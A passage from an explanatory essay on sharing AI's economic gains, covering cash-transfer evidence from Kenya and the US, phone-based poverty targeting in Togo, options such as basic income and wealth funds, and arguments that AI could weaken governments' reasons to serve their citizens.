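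Maharashtra later turned its emergency drought relief into a lasting right to work on demand. *Maharashtra's Employment Guarantee Scheme* traces this right to a popular movement during the drought, but argues that landowners then captured the scheme. In 2005, India gave rural households nationwide a similar right to up to 100 days of paid work a year, but in December 2025 it passed a law to replace the national scheme. A guarantee of work is less useful if machines can do the work better, although the state paid people in 1973 to break stone, much of which lay unused for years.

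### What happens when poor people get cash

Most proposals for sharing AI's gains drop the work requirement. The best evidence on unconditional cash comes from western Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. Each transfer was about 75% of a household's annual income, according to the University of Oxford's *Study Finds Giving Pregnant Women Cash Transfers Cuts Infant Mortality in Half*.

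Large cash grants can raise local incomes without raising prices much. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that randomly chose which of 653 villages would get more of the money. Prices barely rose, even though the grants came to over 15% of the local economy. Neighbours who received nothing also gained, because recipients spent money in local businesses. The $10.5 million in grants raised local incomes by an estimated $26 million, or about $2.50 for each dollar given.

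Prices probably stayed low because shops and mills had been partly idle and could get more stock from nearby towns. A national programme might affect prices more, especially for land. Egger and colleagues disclose that one of them co-founded GiveDirectly, though the random choice of villages limits how much that could have affected the result.

The same grants appear to have saved many children. In *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) collected records of more than 100,000 births and estimated that the money cut deaths before the age of one by 48% and deaths before five by 45%. Women did about half as much work around the time of the birth. Hospital deliveries rose by 45%, which would not have been possible without hospitals to go to. The benefit faded quickly if the cash came more than three months before or after the birth. The households whose children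 benefited most had not increased their other spending much, which suggests a trade-off between health and investment, as Walker and colleagues argue.

Another GiveDirectly trial in Kenya compared a lump sum with roughly the same amount in monthly payments over about two years. The lump sum did better on most economic measures, because people could start a business with it instead of spending it on daily needs.

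American trials have found much smaller benefits. In the largest, which Altman helped fund, the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who got $50 a month. Those who got the larger payment spent more, including on food and rent, but early improvements in their mental health faded and their physical health did not measurably improve. They worked one or two hours a week less and earned roughly $1,500 to $2,000 a year less, not counting the payments. In a separate trial called Baby's First Years, low-income mothers received either $333 or $20 a month. By age four, children whose mothers got the larger payment did no better on the main tests of development.

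These results are disappointing for anyone who hoped cash would transform poor Americans' lives, but they are less relevant to someone who has lost all her pay. Most people in the OpenResearch trial had other income, so it tested the effect of extra money, whereas a person with no wage needs the money for food and rent. Working a little less also does less harm to society if machines can do the work.

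### Finding the people who need it

A government that cannot afford to pay everyone has to decide whom to pay, which is difficult where most people have no payslip or tax record. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo had no register of poor households, so its government worked with GiveDirectly and academic researchers to identify them from their phone use. A machine-learning model trained on survey data estimated poverty from patterns such as how often people called and how much phone credit they bought. The government then sent money by phone to the poorest people.

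The model wrongly left out 4 to 21% fewer poor people than the alternatives the government had considered, which were mostly to pay everyone in the poorest areas or in certain occupations. It still missed roughly half of those it should have reached. A full register of households would have worked better, but Togo did not have one. People without a phone or a voter card could not apply in the usual way, and some of them were probably among the poorest.

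A wrongly excluded person may have nowhere to appeal, since officials cannot easily explain why her phone data made her look too well off to qualify. Paying everyone avoids that injustice but costs far more. Phone data are a reasonable way to choose recipients in an emergency, when the alternative is a cruder guess, but they would be a poor basis for a permanent income because people would learn to change how they used their phones.

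### Five ways to share output

Proposals for sharing AI's gains differ in what they would entitle people to. The costs below are rough estimates that don't account for changes in people's behaviour.

| | Who holds the claim | Who pays | A worked cost | Adopted by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Every adult or resident | Taxpayers | $1,000 a month for 270 million American adults: $3.2 trillion a year, about a tenth of US output | Marshall Islands, about $200 a quarter |
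| Public wealth fund | Every resident, through a dividend | The public, which gives up other uses of the money | $1,000 a year for 340 million Americans: a fund of $8.5 trillion, if it pays out 4% a year | Alaska, since 1982 |
| Tax on capital or AI | Nobody, until the government spends it | Owners, and perhaps their customers | Another 10% of $4 trillion in US company profits: $400 billion, or about $1,200 a person | Profit taxes are common; apparently no national AI tax pays for transfers |
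| Free public services | Anyone who needs them | Taxpayers | Thailand's nearly free health care in 2002: about $28 a member per year | Common, but often poor or missing where incomes are lowest |
| Transfers across borders | Usually nobody | Foreign taxpayers and donors | A dollar a day for 800 million people: $290 billion a year, about a quarter of 1% of world output | Ordinary foreign aid |

A basic income is simple, but inflation can erode its value. In December 2010 Iran began paying almost all its citizens a monthly sum to compensate for higher fuel and bread prices. At first it was worth more than a quarter of a typical household's income. The government then left the amount fixed while prices rose sharply, and within a decade it bought very little. Sen's labourers had the same problem with a fixed money wage. A payment that rose with food prices and rents would be safer, although a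 government could still stop raising it.

Politicians can still cut the payments from a wealth fund, even though it sounds more secure because people seem to own something. Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into a fund and pays each resident a popular dividend, usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no right to money the legislature had not approved.

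Individual shares would be harder to take back. The United States has begun to put $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. If that money grows by 5% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18, which is useful but far too little to replace a wage. If people had larger holdings and could sell them, a family facing a hospital bill might sell its shares in future AI profits for a tiny fraction of their worth, as poor farmers have sold land in emergencies.

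The economist Kaushik Basu, writing in The Manila Times in 2026, also wants to cap how much of the world's wealth any person or small group could hold, a proposal he calls a "universal basic share." He is as concerned about power as about poverty, because a basic income does little to stop a few owners from dominating a government. No government is close to adopting such a cap, and one country could not enforce it alone.

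Free services protect people from rising prices, and people cannot sell their right to see a doctor in an emergency. Cheaper AI could also help governments most directly in providing these services. Penda's tool cost 4 cents a patient in Nairobi. At that price, advice for 100 million clinic visits would cost $4 million, though the nurses, drugs and buildings would still cost far more. People also need cash for rent, so free services can supplement a cash income but cannot replace it.

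### When owners no longer need workers

All these plans depend on governments wanting to share output. In 2025 several writers argued that AI could remove much of their reason to do so. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called this problem the "intelligence curse", by analogy with the resource curse, in which some governments that rely on oil revenue neglect their people. A state that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. That reason weakens if most revenue comes from data centres instead.

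*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument to culture and politics. They think institutions serve people partly because those institutions need people to work, fight, buy and vote. AI could replace these contributions one at a time, without a machine rebellion or a single decision to cut people out, and elections might continue but matter less and less.

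Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that rich countries built their welfare states largely to head off revolution, at a time when their economies and armies needed ordinary people. Elites with capable AI and robots would need neither workers nor soldiers, and so would have no incentive to support a basic income. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and recommends competition policy to keep a few AI companies from gaining that much power.

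The best reply is that voters can have power without being useful to employers. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich countries spend around 8% of their output on public pensions, which politicians are afraid to cut. In 1973, Maharashtra's labourers had almost no harvest to bring in, but the government still paid five million people because it feared the political consequences of letting them starve.

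Both examples differ from the future Drago and Laine describe, because workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old, and Maharashtra's landowners needed their labourers back when it rained. We have not seen a democracy in which most adults are permanently unnecessary to production. Oil states come closest, and their records differ widely. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has saved much of the revenue for the public in a fund worth about $2 trillion. Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship when it found oil, and most of its people stayed poor while the ruling family became very rich. This suggests countries should settle how to share AI income before there is much of it, while workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes.

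A second reply is that fast growth makes sharing cheap, as in the five-household economy, so owners might share to keep social peace. But governments have not ended extreme poverty, even though doing so would take well under 1% of the world's output. The cost of sharing matters less than whether the people who would pay have to answer to the people in need.

Needing customers doesn't give company owners a reason to share their own money, though some optimists argue that it does. If a government taxes a shop owner $10 and gives it to someone who spends it in her shop on goods that cost $6 to supply, she gets her $10 back but has lost $6 worth of goods. She would do better to keep the money and sell to other rich people. Her need for customers does give her a reason to want other people taxed.

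On balance, the argument about lost bargaining power is a serious warning rather than a forecast. It is weakest for citizens of established democracies, at least while elections remain fair, and much stronger for people who cannot vote out the government they depend on.

### People without a vote

A farmer in Malawi is in that position with respect to the countries where most AI income arises. She cannot vote in American elections, American politicians do not depend on her for income tax, and American companies do not need her labour. Kuwait shows how much citizenship can matter. Its citizens receive free health care, housing support and, in many cases, government jobs, while the migrants who do most of the private sector's work get far less. In a global AI economy, most of the world's poor could be in the same position as Kuwait's migrants, or a worse one, because their labour would not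 be needed.

Her own government answers to her at elections, but it has little money to give. Paying every Malawian a dollar a day would cost around two thirds of the country's annual output. The government could tax foreign AI companies' local sales, as Kenya has taxed foreign digital companies since 2021, but poor people spend too little for this to raise much. If Malawians spent 1% of the country's output on AI, a 15% tax would raise less than a dollar per person per year. Trading partners may also retaliate. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Malawi has much less bargaining power than Canada.

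Foreign aid depends on donors' goodwill, so recipients cannot plan around it as safely as they could around a pension. For this reason, Sen does not count hoped-for charity as an entitlement. When the United States dismantled USAID, its aid agency, in 2025, people in other countries who had relied on its clinics could not vote against the politicians responsible.

People in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000, have a stronger claim. Their basic income comes from a trust fund that the United States finances under an agreement between the two governments. The islanders got these terms because the US military wants access to their territory, where it tests missiles, and because the US owed them for its earlier nuclear tests. Few poor countries have anything comparable to offer. Those that mine the metals in computer chips or batteries may have some leverage, but their governments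 can sell the minerals without sharing the proceeds with the poor.

Without such an agreement, one large payment may be safer than a promise of many small ones. A Kenyan household that has spent its $1,000 on a cow or a hospital birth keeps the benefit even if the donor stops giving the following year.
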